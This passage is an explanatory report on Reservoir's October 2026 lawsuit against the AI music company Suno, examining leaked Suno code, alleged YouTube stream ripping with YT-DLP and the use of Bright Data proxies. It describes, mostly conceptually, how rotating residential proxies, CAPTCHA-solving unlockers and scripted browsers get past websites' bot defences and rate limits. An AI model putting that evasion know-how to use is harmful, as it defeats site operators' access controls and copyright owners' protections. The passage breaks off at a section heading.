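# Leaked code and Bright Data proxies as evidence in Reservoir's 2026 lawsuit against Suno

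## The lawsuit, the parties and the three claims

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, makes software that turns a typed request into a complete song, with vocals and instruments, in a few seconds. On October 21, 2026, the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, alleging that it had copied 1,050 Reservoir songs without permission to train its AI models. Much of the complaint concerns how Suno obtained the music. Reservoir relies on Suno source code that a hacker took and that the news site 404 Media reported on in July 2026, and on Suno's alleged use of services from Bright Data, a company that sells tools for collecting data from websites. Reservoir has yet to prove its allegations, and Suno had not responded to the complaint when the copyright news service PayAuthors summarised it the day after it was filed, in *Reservoir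 also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026).

### The two companies

Suno has grown very fast since its product reached the public less than three years ago. By July 2026, it had more than 100 million lifetime users, 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026). Its users were generating 7 million tracks a day. In June 2026, chief executive Shulman announced a new investment round of over $400 million in *The Next Chapter for Suno* (2026), which valued the company at $5.4 billion, including the new money.

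The music industry has been suing Suno for much of that time. Lazarus recounts that the labels' trade group brought a case in June 2024 on behalf of Sony, Universal and Warner. Warner settled in November 2025, and the other two are still in court. Suno has also started to buy licences. *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that Reservoir cites Suno's agreements with Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe as proof that a working market for training licences exists, and that Suno could therefore have paid from the start.

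Reservoir is a smaller and older business. It started in 2007 as a family-owned music publisher, according to Reservoir (2021). A publisher owns or administers songs and collects money when other people record, perform or stream them. The company now trades on Nasdaq, and it took in $41.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Reservoir generated $41.5M in calendar Q2, up 12% YoY*. At that point a board committee was weighing two rival proposals to take the company private.

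Three Reservoir companies are suing. One is the American publisher, Reservoir Media Management, and another is its British subsidiary of the same name. The British subsidiary owns the third, Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. Limited, which carries the name of a publishing house that opened in New York's Tin Pan Alley in 1900. Reservoir bought that house in May 2020. MusicRow (2020) listed "Ring of Fire" and "In the Mood" among the songs included in the purchase, and both are now in the lawsuit.

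The 28-page complaint has the case number 3:26-cv-12305, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reservoir sues Suno for $157.5m over 1,050 songs in AI training data*. Richard Busch of Adams & Reese's Nashville office signed it, together with the San Francisco firm Skaggs Faucette. Busch is best known for winning the "Blurred Lines" case for Marvin Gaye's family. The attached Exhibit A lists the 1,050 songs. Reservoir says that it owns or exclusively controls the US copyright to each song and that all are registered with the US Copyright Office. The body of the complaint names only some of them, including Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now" and "Big Yellow Taxi", Madonna's "Papa Don't Preach", Miles Davis's "So What", Billy Strayhorn's "Lush Life" and Evanescence's "Bring Me to Life".

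On the same day and in the same court, Reservoir also sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the lyrics of 853 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026). That case is about text, whereas the Suno case is mostly about audio, which adds a complication specific to music.

### Two copyrights in one audio file

A piece of recorded music usually carries two copyrights, often with different owners. One protects the composition (the melody and lyrics), which a publisher typically controls. The other protects the sound recording (one fixed performance of that composition), which a record label typically controls.

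Johnny Cash's recording of "Ring of Fire" and the song itself have separate copyrights. A label can sue over copies of the recording, which captures one studio performance by Cash and his band. Reservoir is suing over the copyright in the song, which covers the melody and words. Anyone who downloads the recording also copies the song, so one download can infringe two owners' copyrights. A licence from the label for the recording does not cover the song.

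Every copy of Cash's recording also contains the composition, but the composition can be copied without the recording. A bar band's cover, a bootleg of another singer's live performance, or a piano arrangement on YouTube contains the composition but nothing of Cash's recording. A web page of lyrics contains part of the composition and no recording.

A label suing over Cash's recording must therefore show that Suno copied that recording. Reservoir only has to show that Suno copied some version of the song, by any performer, and a standard such as "In the Mood" must have a great many versions. Reservoir also owns recordings (it says in the complaint that its catalogue includes "tens of thousands of musical compositions and master recordings"), but Exhibit A lists only compositions. Neither Rijo nor Music Business Worldwide explains why.

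### The three counts

Reservoir makes three separate legal claims, which American lawyers call counts.

The first claim, direct copyright infringement, is that Suno itself copied the songs without permission. Training a music model involves copying because the developer has to download and store audio files before the model can learn from them. This claim does not depend on where the files came from. Suno's main defence to the same claim in the labels' litigation is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four statutory factors.

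The second count is circumvention, under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US statute. Section 1201(a) forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, so this count depends on how Suno allegedly collected the material. According to PayAuthors, Reservoir alleges two methods.

One claim concerns stream ripping, which means converting a stream offered only for playback into a file the user can keep. Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025) notes that YouTube's terms of service prohibit it. Reservoir alleges that Suno did it with YT-DL and YT-DLP, free programs for downloading from YouTube, and that these programs defeated YouTube's "rolling cipher", which scrambles the addresses of its media files in a way that keeps changing.

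The other is scraping, the automatic collection of material from websites in bulk. A website can block an internet address that sends it thousands of requests a minute. A scraper can avoid this by sending its requests through a proxy, an intermediary computer whose address the website sees instead of the scraper's. With enough proxies, one company's requests can look like those of many unrelated visitors. Reservoir alleges that Suno bought proxies and "unblocking" tools from Bright Data and used them to get past logins, paywalls and defences against bots. It names YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer and the lyrics site Genius, and alleges that Suno took "millions of songs and lyrics", according to Music Business Worldwide.

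The third count alleges that the scraping removed copyright management information (CMI) from Reservoir's songs. CMI covers the title, author, owner and similar details that accompany a work, and Section 1202 of the same act restricts removing or altering it. This claim is separate from the copying, because in principle a company could strip CMI from a copy it had the right to make.

### What Reservoir is asking for

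For each count Reservoir names a sum. These are statutory damages, which the law sets within a range and which a plaintiff may choose in place of its proven losses. The totals reported by Music Business Worldwide come from multiplying the top of each range by the number of songs:

| Count | Maximum | Songs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | $150,000 | 1,050 | $157,500,000 |
| Circumvention (section 1201) | $2,500 | 1,050 | $2,625,000 |
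| Removal of credits (section 1202) | $25,000 | 1,050 | $26,250,000 |
| All three | | | $186,375,000 |

The $186.4 million is a maximum, and a court could award far less even if Reservoir won on every claim. The $150,000 figure applies only to wilful infringement, which roughly means that the infringer knew it was infringing or did not care. Without wilfulness, the usual maximum is $30,000 a work, which would reduce the first line of the table to $31.5 million. The usual minimum for infringement is $750 a work, while the range starts at $200 for circumvention and $2,500 for removed credits. If Reservoir proved every claim for every song but received the minimum each time, the 1,050 songs would bring in about $3.6 million, roughly a fiftieth of the maximum.

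In its multiplication, Reservoir also assumes exactly one bypass and one removal of credits for each song. Copyright damages are counted per work, however many copies the defendant made, but DMCA damages are counted per act of circumvention and per violation. A court might instead find several acts for a song that Suno took in several versions, or treat a whole run of a program as a single act.

Other publishers have sought the same maximum damages per work. Round Hill Music sued Suno in August 2026 for up to $150,000 a work and said the total might approach or exceed $1 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. Reservoir's claim is smaller because it is calculated from a fixed list of songs.

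Reservoir may still choose to seek its actual losses plus Suno's profits instead of statutory damages. It also wants a jury trial, an injunction, and an accounting of all of Suno's training data and scraping. The accounting would require Suno to disclose what it collected and how.

Reservoir also asks the court to order the impoundment or destruction of unauthorized copies of its songs wherever Suno keeps them, including in "model weights", the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it produces. This may be a more serious threat than the full $186.4 million, which is less than half of what Suno raised in June and about 3.5% of its valuation. An order to destroy the weights would take away the models themselves, but Reservoir would first have to persuade a court that the weights contain copies of its songs.

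### Why the method of collection is in dispute

In most disputes over AI training, a copyright owner must first show that the developer trained on copyrighted work. Suno's admissions have largely removed that need. On October 20, 2026, the day before Reservoir filed, Suno answered the record labels' second suit, which covers 60,202 recordings. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), Suno admitted that it had built its models by showing a program millions of sound recordings and that it had taken training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, but denied that any of this was unlawful. In 2024 it had told the same court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, while respecting paywalls and passwords.

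It is still unclear where else the music came from and what, if anything, Suno bypassed to get it. If Suno took only what any visitor could play for free, its defense rests mainly on fair use, and the second count becomes hard to sustain. Evidence that Suno disguised its requests to get past logins and paywalls would contradict its 2024 account and give Reservoir a claim that does not depend on the copying alone. Reservoir is trying to supply that evidence with the leaked code and the Bright Data allegations.

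The circumvention and credit-removal counts, which depend most directly on how Suno collected the songs, make up $28.9 million of the pleaded total, about 15%. A larger sum, $126 million, depends on Suno's state of mind, which determines whether damages on the first count can rise from $30,000 to $150,000 a song. Evidence that Suno went to some trouble to avoid detection would make it easier to argue that the company knew it was doing wrong.

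Bright Data is not a defendant. Rijo notes that Reservoir describes the company as a supplier of tools and seeks a judgment against Suno alone. PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026) reports that two other music companies had sued Bright Data together with Suno but dropped it on October 19, two days before Reservoir filed. Bright Data therefore has no duty to answer Reservoir's allegations in court. If Reservoir wants Bright Data's records of what Suno bought and how much traffic it sent, it will have to get them by subpoena or from Suno.

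## What the leaked code contains and how it became public

Without Bright Data's records, Reservoir has to describe Suno's scraping largely from code that a hacker stole eleven months before the lawsuit. Most of what the public knows about that code comes from a single news report, whose reporters could not work out some of the details.

### How the code got out

The breach happened on November 25, 2025, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry on a website where people can check whether their details appear in stolen data. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* reports that a hacker using the name ellie.191 got in by hitting a Suno employee with Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself). Shai-Hulud is a "supply-chain" worm, meaning that it reaches its victims through software they install from other people.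 It collects logins for cloud services and for GitHub, a site where many companies store their source code. An intruder with a working GitHub login can copy a company's code without attacking its product.

The hacker gave no particular motive, saying "I like to hack anything and everything." The record labels accused Suno of stream ripping from YouTube in September 2025, two months before the breach, so that accusation cannot have come from the stolen code.

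ellie.191 later approached 404 Media, according to MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries*, and 404 Media published its report on July 15, 2026. Until then the breach had stayed out of the news for almost eight months. Suno had not notified its customers of what it described as a "limited security incident", as SC Media's *Suno AI music generator reportedly hacked, source code allegedly reveals data scraping* (2026) notes.

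The first reports put the number of affected customers in the hundreds of thousands. Five days later, Have I Been Pwned added the stolen data to its collection and counted 55,282,226 email addresses. Its *Suno Data Breach* (2026) also lists phone numbers, for people who had signed up with one, and tens of thousands of purchase records from the payment company Stripe, which include names, physical addresses and the last four digits of payment cards.

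This customer data has no bearing on copyright, but it helps show that the hacker had access to Suno's systems. Have I Been Pwned marks the breach as verified, and some customers in a sample the hacker provided confirmed to 404 Media that they had used Suno. Suno itself acknowledged an incident that mostly involved outdated source code. It would now be hard to argue that the hacker made up the break-in, but the public still depends on 404 Media's reading for most of the specific figures in the code.

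### What 404 Media found

The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. Suno became widely available in March 2024 with version 3 of its model and had reached version 5.5 by March 2026, according to the *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that Gerencia 360 Music, a Californian label and publisher, filed against Suno and Bright Data in August. The code therefore comes from the years around Suno's first widely used model and is weak evidence of how the company gathered music for later ones.

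Several of the figures come from comments, which are notes that programmers leave in code and that the computer ignores when it runs the program. A figure in a comment could therefore be wrong or out of date, and the program would still run the same way.

In one file, 404 Media found a comment naming seven sources that the system would draw on: genius_hq, youtube_music, freesound, jamendo, imp, deezer and ytm_tagged. The comments added that "non-music will be filtered out". A second file, with the name "youtube_music", gave a running count of 2,013,545 music clips as of its last update. In a third file, the reporters found comments giving the size in hours of nine datasets that Suno had created. These seem to be the same seven sources (with "imp" now written "imslp") plus two more:

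| Dataset name in the code | Hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 | 39.9% |
| youtube_music | 113,879 | 29.8% |
| pond5_music | 62,117 | 16.3% |
| imslp | 19,514 | 5.1% |
| genius_hq | 17,615 | 4.6% |
| deezer | 12,287 | 3.2% |
| jamendo | 3,726 | 1.0% |
| free sound | 410 | 0.1% |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 | under 0.1% |
| Total | 381,813 | |

Most of the names are easy to match to a service. Pond5 is a stock music library that belongs to Shutterstock, IMSLP is the International Music Score Library Project, and Jamendo is a licensing platform in Luxembourg. "Ytm" is presumably short for YouTube Music. If so, the two YouTube datasets make up about 70% of the hours.

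The Genius entry is odd because the site does not host songs, although Music Business Worldwide notes that Apple Music subscribers can play tracks and samples through it. Suno may have taken 17,615 hours of audio that way, or it may have matched lyrics from Genius to audio from somewhere else, and the dataset's name fits either explanation.

404 Media also described code for three other tasks. The first was searching YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get vocals without instruments.

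The code also dealt with podcasts. Suno used an online service, PodcastIndex, to identify about 420,000 podcasts that each had at least five half-hour episodes, and it attempted to download about a million hours of them. The million hours looks like a target calculated in advance, since five half-hour episodes from each of 420,000 podcasts come to 1,050,000 hours. Adding it to the table as audio that Suno had obtained would therefore be a mistake. If Suno did get all of it, it would have had more than two and a half times as many hours of speech as of music in the nine datasets.

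The remaining code indicated that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to scrape songs from YouTube. The size of the "youtube_music" file helps explain why a scraper would want proxies. At one download every ten seconds, a single computer would need about 233 days to fetch the file's 2,013,545 clips, and every request would come from the same address.

### How much music this is

The nine datasets total 381,813 hours, which would take 43.6 years to play without a break. 404 Media's description, "at least decades worth of music", is accurate and somewhat conservative.

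The "clips" in the youtube_music dataset are probably whole songs rather than short excerpts. The dataset holds 113,879 hours of audio, or 6,832,740 minutes, and dividing by 2,013,545 clips gives an average of 3.39 minutes (about 3 minutes 24 seconds), roughly the length of an ordinary pop song. The average could hide a mix of very short and very long clips. It may also be inaccurate because the hours and the clip count come from different files, and Suno may have updated one long after the other. Gerencia 360 Music's complaint presents the two figures together, as if they came from one file.

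The same average gives a rough count for the whole collection:

- 381,813 hours × 60 = 22,908,780 minutes
- 22,908,780 minutes ÷ 3.39 minutes per item ≈ 6.75 million items

Suno has acknowledged in court that it trained on "tens of millions of recordings", which presumably means at least 20 million. The hours in the table could hold 20 million recordings only if they averaged 69 seconds each. At song length, 20 million recordings would run for about 1.13 million hours, three times what the nine datasets contain.

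The true count could also be lower than 6.75 million, because Suno may have made ytm_tagged by adding descriptive tags to tracks already in youtube_music. The table would then include some music twice. If every track in youtube_music also appears in ytm_tagged, the total drops to 267,934 hours, or about 4.7 million items.

The reported code seems to describe only part of Suno's training data, perhaps a third or less. 404 Media wrote only that the files gave details of "at least some of the scraping". Suno may have had other datasets at the time and collected far more after its programmers wrote the comments in the code. Suno could therefore have trained on a song that is missing from all nine datasets.

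Pond5 says it holds 2.5 million music tracks. At 3.39 minutes each, Suno's 62,117 hours from Pond5 would be about 1.1 million tracks, or 44% of the library. This is consistent with 404 Media's statement that Suno took a substantial portion of it. Stock tracks may well be shorter than pop songs, in which case the share would be higher.

The Jamendo figure fits even better. Jamendo sued Suno on June 29, 2026, about two weeks before 404 Media's report, over a dataset of roughly 55,600 tracks it had licensed for non-commercial academic use only. If the 3,726 hours in Suno's "jamendo" dataset are those 55,600 tracks, they average 4.0 minutes each, again a normal length for a song. Music Business Worldwide reports that Jamendo dropped the suit in August, so no court tested its claim. Still, Jamendo made the allegation before the code became public, and the two numbers agree well enough to make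 the leaked figures more believable.

### YouTube and the other platforms

The Jamendo example also shows that a dataset's name is weak evidence of how Suno got the files. If Jamendo was right, Suno took a ready-made research collection and had no need to scrape Jamendo's website track by track. 404 Media connected Bright Data's proxies only to YouTube, and could not tell from the files exactly how Suno scraped the other platforms.

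According to Music Business Worldwide, Reservoir's complaint cites 404 Media's report for its allegation that Suno used the proxies on Deezer and Genius too. This is a broader claim than 404 Media made, and it combines two separate parts of the article. The complaint's phrase "millions of songs and lyrics" comes from the opening sentence, which describes what Suno scraped and does not mention Bright Data, while the finding about proxies concerns YouTube. Gerencia 360 Music had made the same allegation in August, before Reservoir did in October, in very similar words and with the same article in the footnote. The same lawyers signed both complaints.

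Reservoir's allegation also covers Bright Data's "unblocking tools", as PayAuthors notes. A proxy alone does not supply a password or a paid subscription. Accounts of 404 Media's report describe proxies in the code but do not mention unblocking tools or Suno getting past a login.

The reported code does not show that Suno used the proxy service on sites other than YouTube, though Reservoir could still turn out to be right. A company that already pays for a proxy service can use it on any website, and it would be a little surprising if Suno had used it only for YouTube. But that is a guess about what a company in Suno's position would do.

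The gap's importance depends on which of Reservoir's points is at issue, but it is small by volume. YouTube accounts for about 70% of the hours, and Suno has already admitted taking training audio from it. Deezer and Genius together account for less than 8%, or around 530,000 items if each is the length of a song. So if Suno did take "millions of songs" from the three services, nearly all of them came from YouTube.

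The smaller datasets matter most to the allegation about paywalls. Music Business Worldwide points out that Deezer and Pond5 both require payment for access. Together they supplied 74,404 hours, about a fifth of the total. Suno might have paid for accounts, used previews, obtained a collection someone else had put together, or found a way around the paywall. The legal consequences of these possibilities are very different, and the leaked code, as reported, does not show which of them happened.

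### Whether Reservoir's lawyers have seen the code

Reservoir may have had evidence beyond 404 Media's article, because one figure in its complaint differs from the article's. According to Music Business Worldwide, Reservoir alleges that a YouTube Music workflow (a series of automated steps) in the code saved 2,057,486 artist records. 404 Media reported 2,013,545 music clips for the "youtube_music" file.

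The two numbers may both be correct, although they are only about 2% apart, close enough to suggest a mix-up. They differ by 43,941, which is hard to explain as a simple typing error, and they count different things. An artist record is presumably an entry about a performer and contains no audio, and a scraper could easily list performers first and fetch their tracks afterwards. If both figures are correct, the artist records should not be added to the clips or treated as two million more songs.

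The source of Reservoir's figure is unclear. It does not appear in Music Business Worldwide's or MusicRadar's accounts of 404 Media's report in July. The lawyers also did not use it in August, when they filed two similar lawsuits. For Round Hill, they cited 404 Media's figures of over two million clips and 113,879 hours, as Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* shows. Two weeks later, they cited the same figures for Gerencia 360 Music, with a footnote to the 404 Media article.

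The Gerencia complaint contains two hints that the lawyers knew of something beyond 404 Media's reporting. In one paragraph, they write that Bright Data's role came to light through "a data hack and public release". If the hacker or anyone else had posted the code publicly, the lawyers could have downloaded it. But they cite 404 Media for that sentence too, and "public release" may just be a loose description of a news story.

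Elsewhere the lawyers write, without citing a source, that the leaked code shows "stem splitting", or separating a recording into its vocals, drums and other instruments. 404 Media had reported searches for a cappella versions, apparently to isolate vocals. That is a related aim, but finding a version without instruments is different from removing the instruments with software. The lawyers may have seen code for stem splitting, or they may have exaggerated what 404 Media reported.

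At least part of the stolen material reached someone other than 404 Media. Have I Been Pwned had the customer records by July 20, because it needed the records themselves to count the 55 million addresses in them. It is unknown whether the source code was shared along with those records.

The most likely explanation is that somebody read the code itself between the end of August and October 21, either for Reservoir or for an analysis that its lawyers then used. An exact count tied to a particular workflow is the kind of detail a person gets from opening the files. But the dates and that detail are the only evidence for this, and the lawyers could have found the number in another publication.

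The strength of Reservoir's evidence depends partly on whether its lawyers have the leaked files or only the article. If they have the files, they can look for the settings that controlled the proxies and check whether Suno ever used the proxies to reach Deezer or Genius, although whether a court may consider stolen code is a separate question. If they have only the article, they know just what any reader of it knows about how Suno reached platforms other than YouTube.

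## Reservoir's argument from the code and the proxies to its own songs

The figures that 404 Media published from Suno's code are totals of clips and hours. They do not identify individual songs, so Reservoir has to get from them to its own 1,050 songs by inference. Its argument begins with an admission by Suno and then brings in the streaming services that carry Reservoir's songs, the leaked code and Bright Data's products. The support is strongest at the start and weakest at the end:

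| Step | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| Suno trained on essentially all good-quality music on the open internet | Suno's own admission in court |
| Reservoir's songs are on every large streaming service | Reservoir's knowledge of its own licences |
| Those services require an account, a subscription or something similar | Reservoir's description, which anyone can check |
| Suno took music from services of this kind, including YouTube Music and Deezer | Press report of hacked code |
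| Suno used Bright Data's proxies on YouTube | Press report of hacked code |
| Suno used Bright Data's proxies and unblocking tools to get past logins and paywalls | Bright Data's advertising, and inference |

### From all music to Reservoir's music

The admission comes from Suno's answer to the labels' first lawsuit, which 404 Media reported at the time in *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on Essentially All Music*. What a company tells one court does not bind it in a different case, but an opponent can use the statement as evidence, and Suno would have trouble contradicting it in a second court.

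According to Rijo, Reservoir argues that a collection this broad "necessarily includes" its songs. It adds that the songs are on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Amazon Music, SoundCloud and Tidal, and concludes that it is a "near certainty" that Suno copied them. This is persuasive for the famous songs, because a company that collected nearly all the good-quality music on the open internet would be very unlikely to miss "Ring of Fire" or "Papa Don't Preach".

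It also helps Reservoir that a copy of any version of a song would be enough. If a song had ten recordings and Suno had an independent, even chance of picking up each one, it would miss all ten about one time in a thousand. The chances are not actually independent, since a scraper that skips a service misses everything on it. Even so, Suno is much more likely to have copied some version of a standard such as "In the Mood" than any one recording of it. The argument helps least with a song that only one artist ever recorded.

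The same lawyers were more cautious seven weeks earlier in their complaint for Gerencia 360 Music. They quoted the same admission and listed the same six services, but concluded only that Suno had "very likely" copied the songs. Reservoir's catalogue may justify the stronger wording, since it has more songs that are widely known.

Suno's admission that it took music from the open internet fits poorly with Reservoir's claim that all six services require "some form of account registration, subscription, or other access credentials". If a song were available only to people with an account, the admission would be weak evidence that Suno had it. If the song was also on the open internet, Suno did not need to break into any service to get it.

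Reservoir can argue both points because they support different claims. A song's presence on the open internet helps to show that Suno copied it, while a login requirement helps to show circumvention. But the copy easiest to connect to Suno will often be one that was available without a login.

YouTube comes closest to supporting both claims. Reservoir's description of the six services is too broad, because anyone can play most YouTube videos without logging in. But Reservoir can still cite YouTube's rolling cipher as a technical barrier.

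YouTube is also the only one of the six services that clearly matches a dataset in the code. Spotify, Amazon Music, SoundCloud and Tidal are not among the nine names that 404 Media listed, and Apple Music has at most an indirect connection through the player on Genius. Gerencia 360 Music wrote in its own complaint that public sources "confirm" that Suno had taken its works from services like Spotify and SoundCloud and from paywalled ones such as Tidal. The reported code does not confirm that, but it may describe only part of what Suno collected, so it does not rule those services out.

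Deezer and Genius still help Reservoir's argument. Deezer is a large subscription service like Spotify, so it probably has Reservoir's best-known songs. Genius accounts for only a small share of the hours, but it matters more to a publisher than that share suggests, because a scraper that saved only the lyrics page for a Reservoir song would still copy part of the song.

### What Bright Data sells

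Reservoir points to Bright Data's products to explain how Suno got the music out of these services. Gerencia 360 Music describes three main kinds: proxy networks, a "Web Unlocker" and a "Scraping Browser".

Suppose a music site allows 100 downloads an hour from each internet address and blocks any address that exceeds the limit. A scraper with one address would need 20,135 hours, or about 2.3 years, to fetch as many clips as Suno's youtube_music file recorded.

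Datacenter proxies, which are addresses on servers in commercial data centres, are the simplest way around such a limit. *Rotating Proxies*, an older page published under Bright Data's former name, Luminati, advertised more than 1.6 million of them. With 1,000 such addresses, each staying within its 100 downloads an hour, the scraper would finish in about 20 hours. However, the site can easily block these addresses in large groups, because they belong to hosting companies and few ordinary listeners connect from them.

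Residential proxies are much harder to block because they use the addresses of home internet connections, and a site that blocked those addresses would risk shutting out its own listeners. Luminati's *Residential Proxy Network* described the addresses as belonging to real people who share their home Wi-Fi. According to Bright Data's technical documentation page *Python SDK*, the company uses a new address for every request and retires any address that a site has flagged.

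Luminati advertised 72 million residential addresses. Downloading each of the two million clips through a different address would use less than 3% of them, and no address would reach the limit of 100 an hour. A download usually takes several requests, but the pool is large enough to cover those too.

This partly supports Gerencia 360 Music's claim that Suno could not have built its collection with comparable "speed, breadth, or efficiency" without Bright Data. The support is clearest for speed. But other companies also rent out proxies, so Suno did not necessarily need Bright Data in particular.

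Proxies hide much less from a service that requires a login, because the service can track each account's activity regardless of its address. Playing the 12,287 hours in Suno's Deezer dataset would take one account almost 17 months without a break. An account that took that much in a few weeks would stand out whatever address it used. Suno could have spread the work over many accounts and used proxies to make them look unrelated, but it would still have needed the accounts. Proxies are therefore most useful on a site that people can use without logging in, which describes YouTube better than Deezer.

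The second product, Web Unlocker, is for sites that test whether a visitor is human. The best-known test is a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that is easier for people than for programs. Sites also check a browser's "fingerprint", the settings and technical details that together make it recognisable. According to Bright Data's *Web Unlocker API*, the customer sends the address of a page and gets its contents back. To fetch them, Bright Data's software imitates an ordinary browser, solves any CAPTCHA, changes its IP address and tries again if the first attempt fails. Luminati's *Unlock and scrape the toughest websites* says the product can also make a request look as if the visitor had just come from a popular or trusted website.

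These tests can undo the advantage of rotating addresses. If the imaginary music site required every new visitor to solve a CAPTCHA, a scraper that changed its address for each download would get a new CAPTCHA every time. It would then need something like Web Unlocker as well as the proxies.

Web Unlocker returns pages as HTML or JSON, which are both text formats. That works for Genius, where the lyrics are on the page. A song on YouTube is a separate media file, so fetching it takes another step.

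The Scraping Browser is a web browser that a program controls remotely. Some sites send a nearly empty page with a script that fills it in. The browser runs the script and gets the full page, which a simple downloader that cannot run scripts would miss. Gerencia 360 Music writes of "puppets" that imitate human visitors, presumably a reference to Puppeteer, a free tool for controlling browsers this way. The browser would not raise the limit of 100 downloads an hour, so a scraper would still need proxies to get around it.

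Gerencia 360 Music lists the barriers that streaming and lyrics sites use. Matching them with the advertised products shows which ones Bright Data's advertising can explain:

| Barrier | What a scraper needs to get past it |
|---|---|
| Limit on requests from each address | Rotating proxies |
| CAPTCHAs and other bot checks | Web Unlocker or a similar tool |
| Pages that need a working browser | Scraping Browser or a similar tool |
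| Terms of service, and robots.txt (a file asking bots to keep out) | Nothing, since a scraper can ignore them |
| Login | An account, or a flaw in the login system |
| Paid subscription | A paid account, or a flaw in the paywall |

Reservoir's allegation about logins and paywalls falls in the last two rows, which Bright Data's advertising supports least. Bright Data promotes Web Unlocker as a way to reach "public web pages", and the functions it lists do not include supplying a password or paying for a subscription. Gerencia quotes a broader slogan, "One API call. Any website. Zero blocks." The slogan appears on Bright Data's site, in *BotD CAPTCHA Solver*, but the text beneath it gives a success rate of 98%. Because the slogan is a sales claim about blocks, it is weak evidence that Web Unlocker can get into paid accounts.

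It is also unclear which product Suno bought. 404 Media mentioned only proxies, but Bright Data says all its scraping products share the same anti-blocking engine. If Suno used one of those products instead of plain proxies, it may well have had CAPTCHA solving. Bright Data's documentation says customers can turn that feature off, so even a purchase record might not show whether Suno used it.

Gerencia and Round Hill, which have the same lawyers as Reservoir, made a stronger claim about the services Bright Data gave Suno. In Round Hill's version, quoted by Music Business Worldwide, the services "are only good for copyright infringement". This is hard to accept as a description of the products, because Luminati listed customers such as advertisers checking their own ads and travel sites tracking competitors' prices. Buying proxies is therefore weak evidence of copying music. The code is better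 evidence because 404 Media found that it connected Suno's proxies to songs on YouTube.

### Stream ripping and scraping through Bright Data

Reservoir treats stream ripping from YouTube and scraping through Bright Data as separate methods, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions, alleging stream-ripping from YouTube* (2026). Reservoir names YT-DLP and YT-DL as the stream-ripping tools. YT-DL is presumably youtube-dl, the older program on which YT-DLP is based.

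Stream ripping does not require Bright Data. When a listener presses play, a script on YouTube's page works out the media file's actual URL, and the player fetches the file piece by piece. YT-DLP works out the URL itself, fetches the same pieces and saves them. Anyone with a laptop can do this for a few songs. YouTube is likely to block an IP address that does it two million times, so proxies become useful at that scale.

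Reservoir has much better evidence for the stream ripping than for the scraping of Deezer or Genius through Bright Data, because Suno has admitted using YT-DLP on YouTube but has made no comparable admission about the scraping.

The two methods may have been one in practice. A proxy only passes on requests from another program and cannot find or save a song by itself. YT-DLP has a setting that sends its traffic through a proxy. The simplest explanation for the reported code is that Suno downloaded from YouTube with YT-DLP, or something like it, and used Bright Data's addresses to avoid being blocked. The proxies would then have been part of the stream ripping, and Reservoir would have only inference to support a claim that Suno separately scraped other services.

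The lawyers had not made this distinction in August. Their complaint for Gerencia 360 Music relies on Bright Data's tools throughout and does not mention YT-DLP or YouTube's rolling cipher. Adding them to Reservoir's complaint gave it a circumvention theory that could survive even if Reservoir never proved what Suno bought from Bright Data. That is a sensible precaution when Bright Data is not a defendant.

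### Allegations "on information and belief"

Gerencia 360 Music made its central allegation "on information and belief", a phrase American plaintiffs use when they have grounds for an allegation but no first-hand knowledge of it. It alleged that Suno's scraping tools bypassed logins, subscriptions and bot defences on services including YouTube and Deezer. According to Gerencia, either Suno did the scraping with Bright Data's tools or Bright Data did it on Suno's behalf.

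If Suno rented proxies, its own programmers would have written and run the scraper, and its code should show what the scraper did. If Bright Data did the collecting instead, Suno might have received finished files, and its code could contain very little about how they were made. Gerencia notes that Bright Data sells ready-made datasets and quotes an advertisement for audio tracks taken from videos and prepared for AI training.

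For YouTube, the reported code fits the first explanation, because 404 Media found signs that Suno used the proxies itself. For Deezer, the reporters could not tell how Suno had obtained the music, so both explanations remain possible. According to PayAuthors' summary, Reservoir alleges that Suno got the songs using Bright Data's tools.

Reservoir can properly make allegations this way because Suno and Bright Data have the purchase records and traffic logs, and Reservoir cannot demand them until its lawsuit is further along. A judge deciding whether a claim may go ahead will generally assume that plausible factual allegations are true. Bright Data's advertising is useful to Reservoir at that stage because Suno needed a great deal of music from sites that block scrapers, and the reported code connects Suno to a company that advertises ways around such blocks.

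At trial Reservoir would need more than advertisements, which cannot show which services Suno bought or where it used them. The dates are also a problem, because Gerencia's lawyers quote product pages that they looked up in July 2026, two or three years after Suno's programmers apparently wrote the code. An invoice from 2023 or 2024 listing Suno's purchases would be much better evidence, especially alongside logs showing which websites the traffic went to.

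## Suno's account of how it gathered its training data

Suno has not said publicly what it bought from Bright Data or where it used it, though it should know. Its account comes from court filings, a blog post, a press statement and two disclosures under California law. Since 2024, its basic position has been that it trained on copyrighted music that anyone could reach online, and that this was legal.

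### The 2024 answer to the record labels

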